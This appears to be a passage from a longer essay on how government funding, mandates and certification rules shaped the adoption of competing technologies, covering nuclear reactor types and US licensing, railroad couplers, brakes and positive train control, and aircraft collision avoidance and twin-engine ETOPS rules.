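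The AEC had already chosen another successor to light water, the sodium-cooled breeder reactor, which produces more fuel than it consumes. The agency gave breeders priority in 1966, when many experts expected uranium to run short. Milton Shaw, its director of reactor development, cut at least three other programmes, including molten salt, to pay for the breeder programme. Also in 1966, the AEC cancelled a gas-cooled reactor at Oak Ridge just before operators were due to load its fuel. Weinberg left the laboratory in 1973 after clashing with officials, partly because he had raised concerns about the safety of large light-water reactors.

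The breeder programme had far more money than molten salt ever did. Its 1968 plan called for 44 sodium test facilities without nuclear fuel and four fast reactors. Even so, Congress cancelled the Clinch River demonstration plant in Tennessee in 1983. The plant's cost had risen sharply, and slower growth in electricity demand had made a uranium shortage less likely.

Argonne's Integral Fast Reactor, another sodium-cooled design, had a stronger claim to be safer. In April 1986, operators of its 19-megawatt prototype in Idaho disabled the automatic shutdown and switched off the main coolant pumps at full power. The core heated up and expanded, more neutrons escaped, and the chain reaction died down without anyone intervening. Congress ended the project in 1994 at the Clinton administration's request. Opponents argued that it would encourage other countries to separate plutonium, which they could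 use in weapons. Supporters replied that the plutonium would stay mixed with other radioactive material and be hard to steal. A design that reduced the risk of a meltdown could still lose on security grounds, especially when few utilities wanted new reactors.

### Licensing rules and the new permits

American licensing rules made it harder to try other reactor designs. The AEC issued the basic rule, known as Part 50, in 1956, and over time regulators built it around light-water technology. Other designs were still allowed, but their developers had to ask for exemptions from requirements that assumed a water-cooled core and do extra work to show that their reactors were safe.

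In March 2026, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the AEC's successor as regulator, issued an alternative called Part 53. According to the NRC (2026), it covers any type of reactor and removes the need for those exemptions. In terms of the flats example, it is closer to a performance rule, since developers can use risk analysis to justify different designs. Part 53 took effect on April 29. It is optional, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells in *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*.

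Approval was possible under the old rules. On March 4, three weeks before it issued Part 53, the NRC approved construction of TerraPower's 345-megawatt sodium-cooled reactor at Kemmerer, Wyoming. The Breakthrough Institute notes in *The NRC Issues Construction Permit for Terrapower's Natrium Reactor* (2026) that the NRC granted this permit under Part 50. It was the first permit in more than 40 years for a commercial reactor that doesn't use light water. Nuclear News reported in *TerraPower begins construction on Natrium power plant in Kemmerer* (2026) that construction began in April. It is hard to say how much of the long gap was due to the rules. American utilities ordered almost no reactors of any type for three decades after 1979, so there were few applications for the rules to obstruct.

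In November, the NRC also approved four 80-megawatt gas-cooled reactors at a Dow chemical site in Texas. The design, X-energy's Xe-100, seals its fuel in coated particles that hold in radioactive material at very high temperatures. World Nuclear News reported in *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026) that the plant's developers expect to need an emergency planning zone of 400 metres, compared with 10 miles for a conventional light-water plant. Nobody has tested that claim on an operating Xe-100. Dow has not decided whether to build the plant, which would also need a separate operating licence.

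Lindberg suggests that a new type of reactor could first become established in a niche market such as industrial heat. The Texas plant would serve such a market, since it would supply steam as well as electricity. The plant is also part of a federal demonstration programme, so the government is again helping to pay for early plants. Dow plans to use the reactors for 60 years, far longer than any AI developer keeps a model in service.

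The government has supported smaller experiments too. By July 4, 2026, four test reactors had started a chain reaction under Department of Energy programmes. One of them is sodium-cooled (Nuclear News, *Aalo Atomics achieves criticality on July 4*, 2026). But the department cannot license commercial reactors (Washington Examiner, *First reactor in Trump pilot program hits milestone*), so the companies must still go to the NRC before they can sell power plants.

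Light water is still attracting new projects. World Nuclear News reported in *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US* (2026) that in September the NRC approved construction of a small boiling-water reactor for the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company. The reactor will be built at Clinch River, the site once intended for the sodium-cooled breeder.

### Was light water the worse design?

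Cowan calls a technology superior if it would have brought the greatest net benefit had it been the one to survive. By this definition, comparing existing reactors cannot settle whether light water was superior, because it has had decades of improvement that most of its rivals never received.

Touran attributes light water's success more simply to how well the early plants ran. The Yankee plant in Massachusetts cost 23 percent less to build than its owners had projected, and Dresden also performed well. The rival designs did poorly in the same period. A sodium-graphite reactor at Hallam, Nebraska, shut down after about two years of component failures. Part of the core of the sodium-cooled Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit melted in 1966. A reactor at Piqua, Ohio, that was cooled by an oil-like liquid became clogged with carbon deposits.

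Light water's head start may partly explain its good results. Cowan cites an estimate that completing the first commercial nuclear plant cut the cost of later ones by 12 percent, and completing the second cut it by a further 4 percent. Naval work had also solved many engineering problems before Yankee opened.

In earlier work, Cowan compared the choice between technologies to a gambler's choice between slot machines with unknown odds. Suppose one machine pays out 60 percent of the time and another 50 percent. The better machine will still lose the first three plays about 6 percent of the time. A gambler who has that bad luck may move to the other machine, find that it pays reasonably well, and never go back. Each attempt at a reactor takes years and costs a great deal of money, so a utility has good reason to stop after one or two failures, and the design it keeps using also improves with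 practice.

Cowan's best evidence comes from heavy-water reactors, because several countries built many of them. They performed better than light-water reactors in data up to 1987, partly because operators can refuel them without shutting them down. Averaging the results by country narrowed the gap but did not close it. The advantage did not last. American light-water plants later produced more than 90 percent of their maximum output, while in 1997 Ontario Hydro decided to take seven of its older heavy-water reactors out of service because of poor management and maintenance.

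The case is weaker for sodium. The Navy tried it alongside pressurised water, and several governments later spent heavily on it. France's 1,200-megawatt Superphénix joined the grid in 1986 and closed in 1997 after repeated problems. The Soviet BN-600 did better, and ran very well after a series of sodium leaks in the early 1990s. Gas cooling also has a mixed record. Britain's later reactors became reliable, but the largest American one, at Fort St. Vrain in Colorado, produced only 15 percent of its possible output over its life, mainly because water kept leaking into the reactor. Molten-salt reactors have run too little for anyone to judge them.

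Cowan's explanation of how light water won is therefore more convincing than the claim that it was inferior. The accident record also doesn't show that any of the rivals would have been safer. Light-water reactor cores melted at Three Mile Island and at Fukushima in Japan in 2011. But a graphite reactor caught fire at Windscale in England in 1957, and the reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 used graphite as its moderator and water as coolant, a combination in which boiling could speed up the chain reaction.

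## Laws that require a device: railroad brakes, couplers and train control

The US government influenced reactor design mainly by paying for reactors, but it influenced train design by ordering railroads to fit safety equipment at their own expense. The Safety Appliance Act of 1893 required automatic couplers and power brakes. Aldrich, in *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970*, calls it the first federal law intended primarily to make work safer. In 2008 Congress required a system that stops a train when its driver makes certain dangerous mistakes. Railroads missed the first deadline under both laws but eventually complied.

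### Links, pins and hand brakes

In the 1860s, American railroad workers joined cars with an iron loop, called a link, held by a pin at each end. According to Linda Hall Library's *Evolution of Couplers and Brakes on 19th Century Railroads*, a worker stood between two cars as one rolled towards the other, guided the link into its socket and dropped a pin through it. To uncouple the cars, a worker had to go between them again and pull out a pin. Hutchinson's *A Dangerous Ride* (2012) tells of John Restorf, who caught his foot on a railroad tie in October 1877 while jogging between two moving cars to uncouple them. The cars severed both his lower legs, and he died 13 days later.

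Braking killed even more men than coupling. Each freight car had its own brake, and brakemen turned the handwheels from the tops of moving trains. In 1889, according to Aldrich, coupling killed 1.73 of every 1,000 American trainmen, while falls from cars and blows from overhead obstructions killed 3.25.

Eli Janney, a dry goods clerk in Virginia, patented a safer coupler in 1873. The iron couplers on two cars hook together like the fingers of two hands. They lock when the cars meet, and a worker releases them with a lever at the side of the car.

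George Westinghouse patented an air brake in 1869 and later made it automatic. Usselman (1984), in *Air Brakes for Freight Trains*, explains how the automatic brake works. A pipe of compressed air runs the length of the train, and each car has its own air tank. The brakes stay off while the pressure in the pipe is high. To stop, the driver lets air out of the pipe. The drop in pressure makes a valve on each car send air from the tank into a cylinder, which applies the brakes. If the train breaks in two, air escapes from the broken pipe and the brakes come on by themselves.

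### Why freight trains went without

Railroads soon fitted this equipment to passenger trains. By 1889, more than 90 percent of passenger cars had automatic air brakes, compared with fewer than 8 percent of freight cars. The gap for couplers was just as wide. Passenger cars rarely left their own railroad, but freight cars passed from one company to another so that nobody had to unload and reload the goods.

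This exchange of cars meant that a railroad gained little by acting alone. If a share $p$ of all freight cars have automatic couplers and the cars mix at random, the chance that two neighbouring cars both have them is $p^2$. Only about 6 percent of couplings are automatic when a quarter of the cars have them, compared with 81 percent when nine tenths do. In Arthur's terms, the coupler had increasing returns, and the first buyers got very little for their money. Air brakes had a similar problem, because a car without an air pipe cuts off the air supply to all the cars behind it.

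The Master Car Builders' Association, a society of managers who bought and repaired cars, tried to solve this by agreeing on standards. In 1886 and 1887 it held brake trials on the Chicago, Burlington and Quincy Railroad. On long trains, the drop in air pressure took so long to reach the rear that the front cars braked first. Westinghouse then enlarged the pipe and changed the valve so that each car also let air out of the pipe. This made the pressure drop travel down the train almost immediately.

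In 1887 the association adopted the Janney type as its standard coupler. The next year, its manufacturer gave up part of its patent rights so that other companies could sell compatible couplers. But the standard was only a recommendation. According to Invention & Technology's *The Strongest Handshake In The World*, fewer than a tenth of the nearly one million freight cars had safety couplers in 1888, and each railroad seemed to be waiting for the others.

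Railroad lobbyists put the cost of the new equipment at $25 million to $30 million. The companies avoided most of the cost of accidents, because courts usually held that a worker had accepted the risks of the job or was partly at fault. Aldrich estimates that a worker's death cost a railroad perhaps $200. At that rate, the 310 coupling deaths of 1893 would have cost the whole industry about $62,000.

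The new equipment also made railroads more productive, which Aldrich gives as one reason they began to install it after 1888. The economic historian Albert Fishlow thought air brakes brought a modest gain compared with steel rails, and that the railroads' delay was rational. Usselman objects that managers at the time did not know what the economic effects would be. Even if Fishlow is right, the delay was rational only for the companies, because trainmen bore most of the harm.

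### The Safety Appliance Act

Several states passed coupler laws in the 1880s, but the laws were ineffective and sometimes conflicted. *The Federal Railroad Safety Program* (McDonald, 1993) says that these conflicts led part of the industry to favour a federal law, although railroads generally opposed regulation because of the cost. Lorenzo Coffin, an Iowa farmer and part-time preacher, began campaigning after seeing a brakeman's hand crushed. The Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), the federal railroad regulator, added pressure by publishing its first accident statistics. President Benjamin Harrison told Congress that trainmen faced "a peril of life and limb as great as that of a soldier" in wartime.

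Congress's *An act to promote the safety of employees and travelers upon railroads* gave railroads until January 1, 1898, to equip every car in interstate traffic with couplers that locked automatically on impact and that workers could release without going between the cars. Each train also needed enough cars with power brakes for the driver to control its speed without hand brakes. The fine was $100 for each violation.

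The act also let a railroad that had fitted the required brakes refuse cars without them from other lines. It gave the railroads' own association 90 days to choose a standard height for the bars that held the couplers. If the association failed, the ICC would choose. Workers injured by illegal equipment gained a stronger case in court, because a railroad could no longer argue that they had accepted the risk by staying in the job.

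Congress allowed the ICC to extend the deadline for good cause. Many railroads said the depression of the mid-1890s had kept them from buying air brakes, and in December 1897 the commission gave them two more years. In return, the railroads had to report their progress twice a year, according to the government's Monthly Catalog, under *Extension of time to comply with sec. 1 and 2*. By the middle of 1898, 68 percent of cars had safety couplers. A second extension moved the deadline to August 1, 1900.

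Four days after that, a brakeman named Johnson tried to couple a locomotive to a dining car at Promontory, Utah. Both had automatic couplers, but the two types would not lock together, so Johnson had to go between them and lost a hand. A lower court held that the railroad had complied with the law because each coupler worked with others of its own kind. The Supreme Court disagreed in 1904. Chief Justice Fuller wrote that Congress had required no particular design, but that the couplers railroads used had to work with one another.

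This part of the act was closer to a performance rule than a design rule, and the industry had already settled on a design that could meet it, so Congress did not have to choose among the 47 styles of coupler in use in 1891. But a performance rule can leave gaps, as Johnson's case shows. Congress closed this gap in 1903 by amending the law to state that it applied whether or not the couplers were of the same make or type.

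### How much did the law achieve?

McDonald reprints a trade journal's figures for trainmen killed and injured while coupling and uncoupling cars. The last two columns turn them into rates.

| Year | Trainmen | Killed | Injured | Killed per 1,000 | Injured per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1893 | 179,636 | 310 | 8,753 | 1.73 | 48.7 |
| 1894 | 160,033 | 181 | 5,539 | 1.13 | 34.6 |
| 1897 | 161,397 | 147 | 4,698 | 0.91 | 29.1 |
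| 1900 | 191,198 | 188 | 3,803 | 0.98 | 19.9 |
| 1902 | 225,422 | 141 | 2,457 | 0.63 | 10.9 |
| 1904 | 253,834 | 269 | 3,506 | 1.06 | 13.8 |
| 1908 | 281,645 | 198 | 3,116 | 0.70 | 11.1 |

Between 1893 and 1908, the death rate fell by 59 percent and the injury rate by 77 percent. But much of the fall in deaths came in the first year, when the deadline was still far off and railroads were employing fewer men. Measured from 1894, the death rate fell by 38 percent and the injury rate by 68 percent. According to the journal, better reporting in later years might have hidden some of the improvement.

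British figures give a rough idea of what might have happened without the American law. Aldrich reports that the coupling death rate among British trainmen fell by 21 percent between 1889 and 1901, from 0.94 to 0.74 per 1,000. The American rate fell by 55 percent over the same years, from 1.73 to 0.78. The two railroad systems differed in many ways, so the whole difference cannot be attributed to the law.

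Historians disagree about how much of the change the law caused. Hutchinson credits the act with raising the share of freight trains with automatic couplers from about 6 percent in 1889 to about 98 percent in 1901. Aldrich describes a change that was already under way when Congress passed the law. Hutchinson's own figures partly support this. About 10 percent of all railroad equipment had automatic couplers in 1890 and about 25 percent in 1893, a rise of about five percentage points a year, compared with about eight a year from 1893 to the middle of 1898. Adoption might have sped up anyway as the couplers became more common. The law probably made the most difference to the railroads that would have waited longest. Because freight cars moved all over the country, a few such railroads could have prolonged the old danger for years.

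Railroads also had to keep the equipment working after they installed it. In 1904 the ICC reported that 20 percent of cars had defective couplers, which Hutchinson considers the main reason that coupling still killed about 250 people in 1903. By 1910 the share of cars with defective couplers had fallen to about 1 percent. The Supreme Court ruled in 1908 that a railroad could not excuse faulty safety equipment by showing that it had taken reasonable care. In 1903 Congress required power brakes on at least 50 percent of the cars in each train, and the ICC raised that minimum to 75 percent in 1905 and 85 percent in 1910.

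### Early orders for automatic train control

Couplers and brakes did not keep a driver from passing a red signal. In June 1922, after years of studies, the ICC ordered 49 railroads to install automatic train-control equipment on busy lines. In January 1924, it ordered another 47 to do the same.

*I. C. C. Modifies Train Control Order* (1924) reports that in July, after six months, the commission suspended the second order "until further action" for the railroads it had newly named. Unlike the coupler extensions, the suspension set no new deadline.

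In 1947 the ICC instead required automatic stops, automatic control or signals inside the cab only on lines where trains could exceed 79 miles per hour. A railroad could therefore avoid the expense by running its trains more slowly.

### Positive train control

After a collision at Chatsworth, California, in 2008, Congress returned to the problem with that year's Rail Safety Improvement Act, which required positive train control (PTC) on many main lines. According to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Positive Train Control (PTC)*, the system is meant to prevent collisions between trains, derailments caused by speeding, entry into places where people are working on the track, and movement through a switch (a set of points) left in the wrong position.

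In a typical system, a computer on the locomotive tracks the train's position and speed. It receives information by radio about signals, switches and how far the train may go, and calculates the train's stopping distance. For a train moving at speed $v$ and slowing at a steady rate $a$, that distance is $v^2/2a$. At 25 metres per second (56 miles per hour), a train that slows by 0.25 metres per second each second needs 1,250 metres. The computer warns the driver as the train nears the point where braking must begin, and applies the brakes if the driver does not. An airliner's collision-avoidance system, by contrast, normally relies on the pilot to carry out its instructions.

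PTC raised the problem of exchange again, this time in software. Railroads often run trains on one another's tracks, so a locomotive must be able to read the signals and track data of whichever railroad owns the line. The 41 railroads covered by the mandate also varied widely. AASHTO Journal's *PTC Technology in Place on Mandated Rail Lines* lists seven large freight companies, Amtrak, 28 commuter railroads and five other freight lines. Each needed government certification, and Luczak's *100% PTC* reports that nearly 100 organisations took part in the work.

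The original deadline for positive train control (PTC) was 2015. Congress moved it to the end of 2018, and railroads that met certain conditions could have until the end of 2020. By June 2019, PTC was running on about 50,300 miles of route, or 87 percent of the total, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Next Steps for Positive Train Control Implementation* (2019). But GAO, the auditing office of Congress, found that at the end of 2019 more than three quarters of the railroads were still in advanced testing or had PTC only on their own tracks. Several had tight schedules that left less room for problems with software and suppliers.

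The Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced on December 29, two days before the final deadline, that PTC was operating on all 57,536 required miles. It had certified every system, and the railroads reported that their equipment worked together.

In 2018, accident investigators told Congress that PTC could have prevented 22 of the accidents they had investigated since the 2008 act. GAO mentions one of them, the December 2017 derailment of an Amtrak train near DuPont, Washington, which killed three passengers and injured 57 people. It happened two years after the original deadline. Still, a fixed deadline could not replace the engineering work needed to make dozens of railroads' systems work together.

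### The mandate that did not last

The federal government required electronically controlled brakes for oil trains in 2015 and repealed the rule in 2018. These brakes send the driver's command as an electrical signal, which reaches every car almost at once. An ordinary air brake passes the command along the train as a drop in pressure, which is slower, and this weakness showed up in the trials of the 1880s.

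The timing of the repeal may help explain why the other mandates survived. Three years after Congress passed the coupler law, the first deadline was still almost two years away, and at the same point after the 2008 act, railroads had about four years left to install PTC. A mandate is probably easiest to repeal at this stage, before many firms have spent much on it. Later, firms that have paid have a reason to want the others to follow. For example, a railroad with automatic couplers on all its own cars still had to send workers into danger whenever an older car arrived from another line.

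It also matters who can undo the requirement. Congress wrote the coupler and PTC mandates into statutes, so railroads needed a new law to remove them. An agency can withdraw its own regulation, and the ICC suspended its train-control order in 1924. Both statutes did, however, let regulators give struggling railroads more time if they met conditions and a new deadline.

The argument over safety mandates started again after a freight train derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, in 2023. Members of Congress introduced the Railway Safety Act, which would set rules for the size of train crews and federal standards for trackside detectors. In *The Wrong Track*, Stout (2026) opposes the bill, arguing that prescriptive rules could hold back innovation. Stout points out that accident rates have fallen over the past two decades and credits private investment for most of the improvement. But the railroads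 made some of that investment because Congress had ordered them to install positive train control (PTC), so the record doesn't clearly show what they would have done on their own.

The use of automatic couplers no longer depends much on enforcement, because a railroad that went back to links and pins could not exchange cars with the others. American freight trains still use Janney's basic design. Train control is easier to abandon, because a train can run without it. In 1937 Congress made it illegal for railroads to remove signal and train-control systems they had already installed, and assigned the ICC to inspect them.

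## Certification rules: collision avoidance and twin-engine aircraft

Congress ordered railroads to rebuild trains that were already running. An aviation regulator can step in earlier, because airlines may not carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the regulator has approved its design. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves a design by issuing a type certificate, which covers one model of airframe, engine or propeller. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Safer Skies with TCAS* (1989), a study for Congress, anyone who alters a certified design in a way that could affect safety needs an amended or supplemental certificate, and extensive changes require a new one.

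In Arthur's terms, the regulator can refuse a design before it has any adopters, when no airline has yet trained pilots or bought spare parts for it. The manufacturer may have spent billions by then, so it needs to know early which standards its aircraft must meet. Regulators also write operating rules for where a certified aircraft may fly and what equipment it must carry.

American regulators used these powers to require one collision-avoidance system, which airliners still carry more than 30 years later. They also kept twin-engine airliners off long ocean routes for decades, but allowed them on those routes as engines became more reliable.

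### Choosing a collision-avoidance system

After two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, the industry began looking for a device that would warn pilots of a possible collision when air traffic control failed. Engineers first tried devices that needed no cooperation from the other aircraft. These proved impractical because two pilots trying to avoid each other might both climb. The aircraft needed a reliable way to coordinate which would climb and which would descend.

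Manufacturers then developed systems in which aircraft exchanged signals through special equipment. The FAA tested three of them between 1971 and 1975. They worked in staged encounters but would have given too many false alarms near busy airports. They also offered no protection against an aircraft without the same equipment.

The winning system used transponders, the radios that answer air traffic control radar with an identifying code and, in many aircraft, the altitude. Airliners, military aircraft and much of the private fleet already carried them. Harman (1989), in *TCAS*, writes that engineers followed a ground rule throughout that they could not modify existing transponders. In 1981 the FAA chose this approach and named it the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS.

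The ground rule avoided the problem that had held back automatic couplers. If a quarter of aircraft carry a system that works only with its own kind, it covers 6 percent of random encounters, the same share as with couplers. At the same adoption rate, a system that can detect any aircraft with an altitude-reporting transponder covers 44 percent, provided all aircraft have one. Only one of the two aircraft needs the new equipment, so the first airline to buy TCAS would benefit at once.

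### How TCAS II works

TCAS II, the version for airliners, sends a radio signal that triggers replies from nearby transponders. The delay before a reply gives the other aircraft's distance, and the reply can contain its altitude. The computer divides the distance by the closing speed to estimate the time until the aircraft meet. Two jets flying head-on at 450 knots each close at a quarter of a nautical mile per second, so at 10 nautical miles apart they have 40 seconds.

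The system first calls out "Traffic, traffic" so the pilots can look for the other aircraft. If the danger continues, it tells them to climb or descend, typically with about 25 seconds left. The pilots should begin within five seconds and usually aim for 1,500 feet per minute, which moves the aircraft almost 500 feet in the remaining 20 seconds.

When both aircraft have TCAS II, the first to detect the threat chooses a direction and transmits its choice, and the other takes the opposite one. Occasionally both choose the same direction at once, and the aircraft with the higher transponder address then reverses its choice. In a booklet on the system, the FAA tells pilots to follow TCAS even when it conflicts with an instruction from air traffic control.

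The FAA let manufacturers design the rest of the equipment in different ways as long as it met minimum standards, but it required them all to use the same logic for this exchange. The Supreme Court had taken a similar position on couplers in 1904.

### The 1987 law and its deadline

In 1986 an airliner and a small private aircraft collided over Cerritos, California, killing 82 people. Congress responded in December 1987 with a law requiring every passenger aircraft with more than 30 seats, including foreign ones, to carry the collision avoidance system TCAS II in American airspace after December 30, 1991.

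The Office of Technology Assessment found that TCAS II worked well but that nobody knew how it would perform across a whole fleet. By early 1989, no more than two airliners with the system had flown at the same time. Installing it took 500 to 1,000 hours of labour per aircraft and kept each one on the ground for about five days. The industry needed about 1,000 more technicians while it was also having to repair ageing aircraft and install wind-shear warnings.

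Airlines had reason to delay, because early buyers might have to pay for modifications. Under their existing plans, the share of the fleet with TCAS II could jump from under 10 percent to over 80 percent within 12 months. A hidden fault might then appear in thousands of aircraft at once. The office proposed equipping 15 to 30 percent of the fleet by the end of 1990 as a trial. It suggested that Congress consider a later final deadline, but only with conditions that would make airlines start promptly. It warned that an airline that finished on time would be at a disadvantage if its competitors received extensions.

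An earlier mandate had similar problems. In December 1974 the FAA gave airlines one year to install devices that warn pilots when they are about to fly into the ground. False alarms eroded pilots' trust. The FAA extended the deadline by six months, but some airlines still took until the end of 1976 to comply. Even so, such crashes became much rarer.

Congress moved the TCAS deadline to the end of 1993. The first production units entered regular service in June 1990, and by May 1993 engineers had revised the software to reduce false alarms at low altitude.

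### From an American rule to a worldwide one

Foreign airlines objected that the United States should have waited for standards from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations aviation agency. Some critics thought the law might breach the convention that governs international aviation. But airlines that wanted to fly to the United States had to comply, and their long-range aircraft carried TCAS II into Europe and Asia. Some airlines then fitted it to their short-haul aircraft.

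Europe required TCAS II on larger aircraft from January 2000. Regulators gave some operators temporary exemptions but ended them in September 2001. According to a paper presented to ICAO, operators that still had not installed it could no longer fly many of their aircraft in European airspace. A Saudi Boeing 747 and a Kazakh cargo aircraft collided in India in 1996, and ICAO later required the system worldwide from 2003.

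These rules did not cover military aircraft. In 1997 a German air force Tupolev and an American military transport collided off Namibia. Several countries then voluntarily began fitting TCAS to military tankers and transports.

### The Überlingen collision

On July 1, 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a cargo Boeing 757 collided over Überlingen, Germany, killing 71 people. The onboard collision avoidance system, TCAS, instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. An air traffic controller, who noticed the danger late, told the Tupolev's crew to descend. They obeyed the controller, so both aircraft descended.

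The collision-avoidance software could reverse its instructions in some encounters, but could fail to when two converging aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other in height. A near-collision of this kind happened in Japan in 2001. Engineers changed the software to allow more reversals. Some pilots had also responded to the instruction "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" by climbing or descending faster, and engineers replaced it with "Level off, level off".

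*Collision risk due to TCAS safety issues* (2010), a study by Europe's air traffic organisation, EUROCONTROL, estimated that the two faults created a risk of 2.7 collisions per 100 million flight hours. That would mean one collision in Europe every three years, more than 25 times the tolerable rate. The standard for the corrected software, version 7.1, appeared in 2008, six years after the collision. Europe now requires this version, according to *TCAS II version 7.1*. The worldwide mandate had spread the same faults along with the protection, and the correction had to go through standards bodies and be installed on each aircraft.

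### How much TCAS reduces the risk

Mid-air collisions are too rare for researchers to measure the benefit of TCAS by counting them, so they rely mainly on simulations. In the FAA's safety studies, TCAS reduced near-collisions by more than 90 percent, even after including the few it caused. According to a EUROCONTROL safety letter, collision risk falls by a factor of 25 when both aircraft have TCAS and both crews follow its instructions, and by less if one crew does not.

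The actual collision record also suggests that TCAS reduces collisions. Kuchar and Drumm (2007), in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*, report that jet airliners' annual flying hours had more than quadrupled since 1970, while their rate of mid-air collisions had fallen about tenfold, to one per 100 million hours. Better radar and air traffic control account for some of that fall, so we cannot isolate the effect of TCAS.

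### Why successors use the same transponders

The 1987 law also required TCAS II units to be upgradable to a planned successor, TCAS III, which would issue instructions to turn as well as to climb or descend. The Office of Technology Assessment thought this requirement premature because the standards for TCAS III were unfinished, and TCAS III never entered service.

A successor, ACAS X, replaces the hand-written decision rules with a table of actions that a computer has optimised in advance. Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013), in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*, explain that the old logic is hard to modify and hard to adapt to new sources of traffic information. According to the *European ACAS Xa CP1 validation report*, the airliner version gave about 60 percent fewer instructions than TCAS II. It also improved safety by 16 to 24 percent when pilots obeyed,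 although it did slightly worse in some encounters at middle altitudes.

Airlines will replace TCAS II gradually, so an aircraft with ACAS X must be able to avoid thousands of aircraft without it. ACAS X therefore interrogates the same transponders and uses the same radio link to coordinate which aircraft climbs. The TCAS mandate had made those transponders even more common. TCAS II needs an advanced type of transponder to work, the 1987 law led the FAA to require altitude reporting in more airspace, and ICAO required altitude-reporting transponders alongside TCAS. A designer can now change how the computer makes decisions much more easily than how aircraft communicate. Relying on the same transponders also preserves a weakness of TCAS, which cannot detect an aircraft whose transponder is missing or switched off.

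### The Potomac collision and a new receiver

On January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided over the Potomac River near Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. The jet had TCAS, but the collision happened at about 300 feet, and TCAS does not issue instructions to climb or descend that close to the ground.

Aircraft near busy airports must normally carry ADS-B Out, which broadcasts their position, but they need not carry ADS-B In, which receives other aircraft's broadcasts and shows them to the pilots. The helicopter's crew had ADS-B Out switched off for security reasons, and investigators found that it would not have worked anyway. But the jet was broadcasting its position, so a receiver in the helicopter could have displayed it. JC Post's *Moran celebrates safety reform deal to prevent another DC midair collision* (2026) reports that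 Jennifer Homendy, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, said ADS-B In on both aircraft would have prevented the collision.

The Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act, which would require ADS-B In, in December 2025. The House voted 264 to 133 for it in February 2026, according to DLA Piper (2026), short of the two-thirds required under the procedure in use. The Pentagon had withdrawn its support. The House passed a rival bill in April, and in November negotiators agreed on the civilian provisions but were still arguing over military aircraft.

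Lawmakers announced a final agreement on December 7. Aircraft that must already carry ADS-B Out would need ADS-B In by the end of 2031, according to Walsh's *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements* (2026). Military crews could no longer switch off their broadcasts on routine or training flights, although special missions would keep an exception. Larger airliners would need a receiver built into the cockpit, and some operators could get two more years to install it, according to IANS's *US lawmakers reach aviation safety deal* (2026). Congress had not passed the agreement as of December 8.

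### The sixty-minute rule

The second preference was for more than two engines. An American rule of 1953 required aircraft with two or three engines to stay within 60 minutes' flight of a suitable airport, measured at their speed with one engine out. In 1964, according to a timeline by Boeing (2018), regulators relaxed the rule for three-engined jets but not for twins.

Under the 60-minute rule, a twin flying at 400 knots could go no more than 400 nautical miles from an airport. Twins could still cross the North Atlantic, but they had to take an indirect route to stay within reach of Iceland or Greenland. An airline that wanted the direct route had to use an aircraft with three or four engines and pay for the extra fuel and maintenance. The rule therefore made twins much less useful on the routes where their lower running costs would have saved the most. Airlines later used four engines as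 a selling point in their advertising.

By the 1980s, jet engines had become far more reliable than the piston engines of 1953. In 1985 the FAA began letting approved twin-engine aircraft fly up to 120 minutes from an airport, under a programme called ETOPS (extended-range twin-engine operations). A TWA Boeing 767 made the first such ocean crossing that February, from Boston to Paris. In 1988 the FAA added a 180-minute limit, which opened about 95 percent of the planet to twins, according to MiGFlug's *Engines Turn or Passengers Swim*.

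Each extension depends on how often engines shut down in flight across the worldwide fleet with that combination of aircraft and engine. The limit is one shutdown per 20,000 engine-hours for 120 minutes and one per 50,000 for 180 minutes. Beyond 180 minutes, it is one per 100,000, as SKYbrary's *Extended Range Operations* also states.

### The chance of losing both engines

Let $\lambda$ be the chance that an engine shuts down in any given hour, $T$ the length of the flight in hours and $D$ the time needed to reach an airport. The chance that one of the two engines shuts down during the flight is about $2\lambda T$. The chance that the other then shuts down before landing is about $\lambda D$. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is

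$$2\lambda T \times \lambda D = 2\lambda^2 T D$$

For a seven-hour flight with a 180-minute limit, $\lambda$ is 0.00002 and $D$ is 3, so the result is $2 \times 0.00002^2 \times 7 \times 3$, or about one in 60 million. The table gives the same calculation for three limits, including the 330 minutes that the FAA approved for the Boeing 777 in 2011.

| Longest diversion | Maximum shutdown rate | Chance that the second engine fails during the diversion | Chance of losing both on a seven-hour flight |
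|---|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 1 in 20,000 hours | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 14 million |
| 180 minutes | 1 in 50,000 hours | 1 in 17,000 | 1 in 60 million |
| 330 minutes | 1 in 100,000 hours | 1 in 18,000 | 1 in 130 million |

Lower shutdown rates reduce the calculated risk even as the permitted distance grows, because the risk depends on the square of the shutdown rate but is only proportional to the diversion time. The figures overstate the risk in one respect, because they are calculated as if the aircraft were always as far from an airport as the rule allows.

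The weak assumption is that the engines fail independently. Both draw on the same fuel supply and fly through the same air, and the same people often maintain them. In 2001 an Air Transat Airbus leaked fuel over the Atlantic, lost both engines and glided to the Azores. Suppose that one shutdown in 1,000 has a cause that also stops the other engine. At the 180-minute limit of 0.00002 shutdowns per engine per hour, the chance of losing both on a seven-hour flight is then at least $2 \times 0.00002 \times 7 \times 0.001$, or about one in 3.6 million. That is 17 times the risk calculated for independent failures.

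Extra engines offer little protection against a problem that affects all of them. In 1982 volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways 747 near Java, though the crew restarted them. The next year, mechanics left oil seals off all three engines of an Eastern Air Lines jet, and the crew landed in Miami on one engine after the other two failed.

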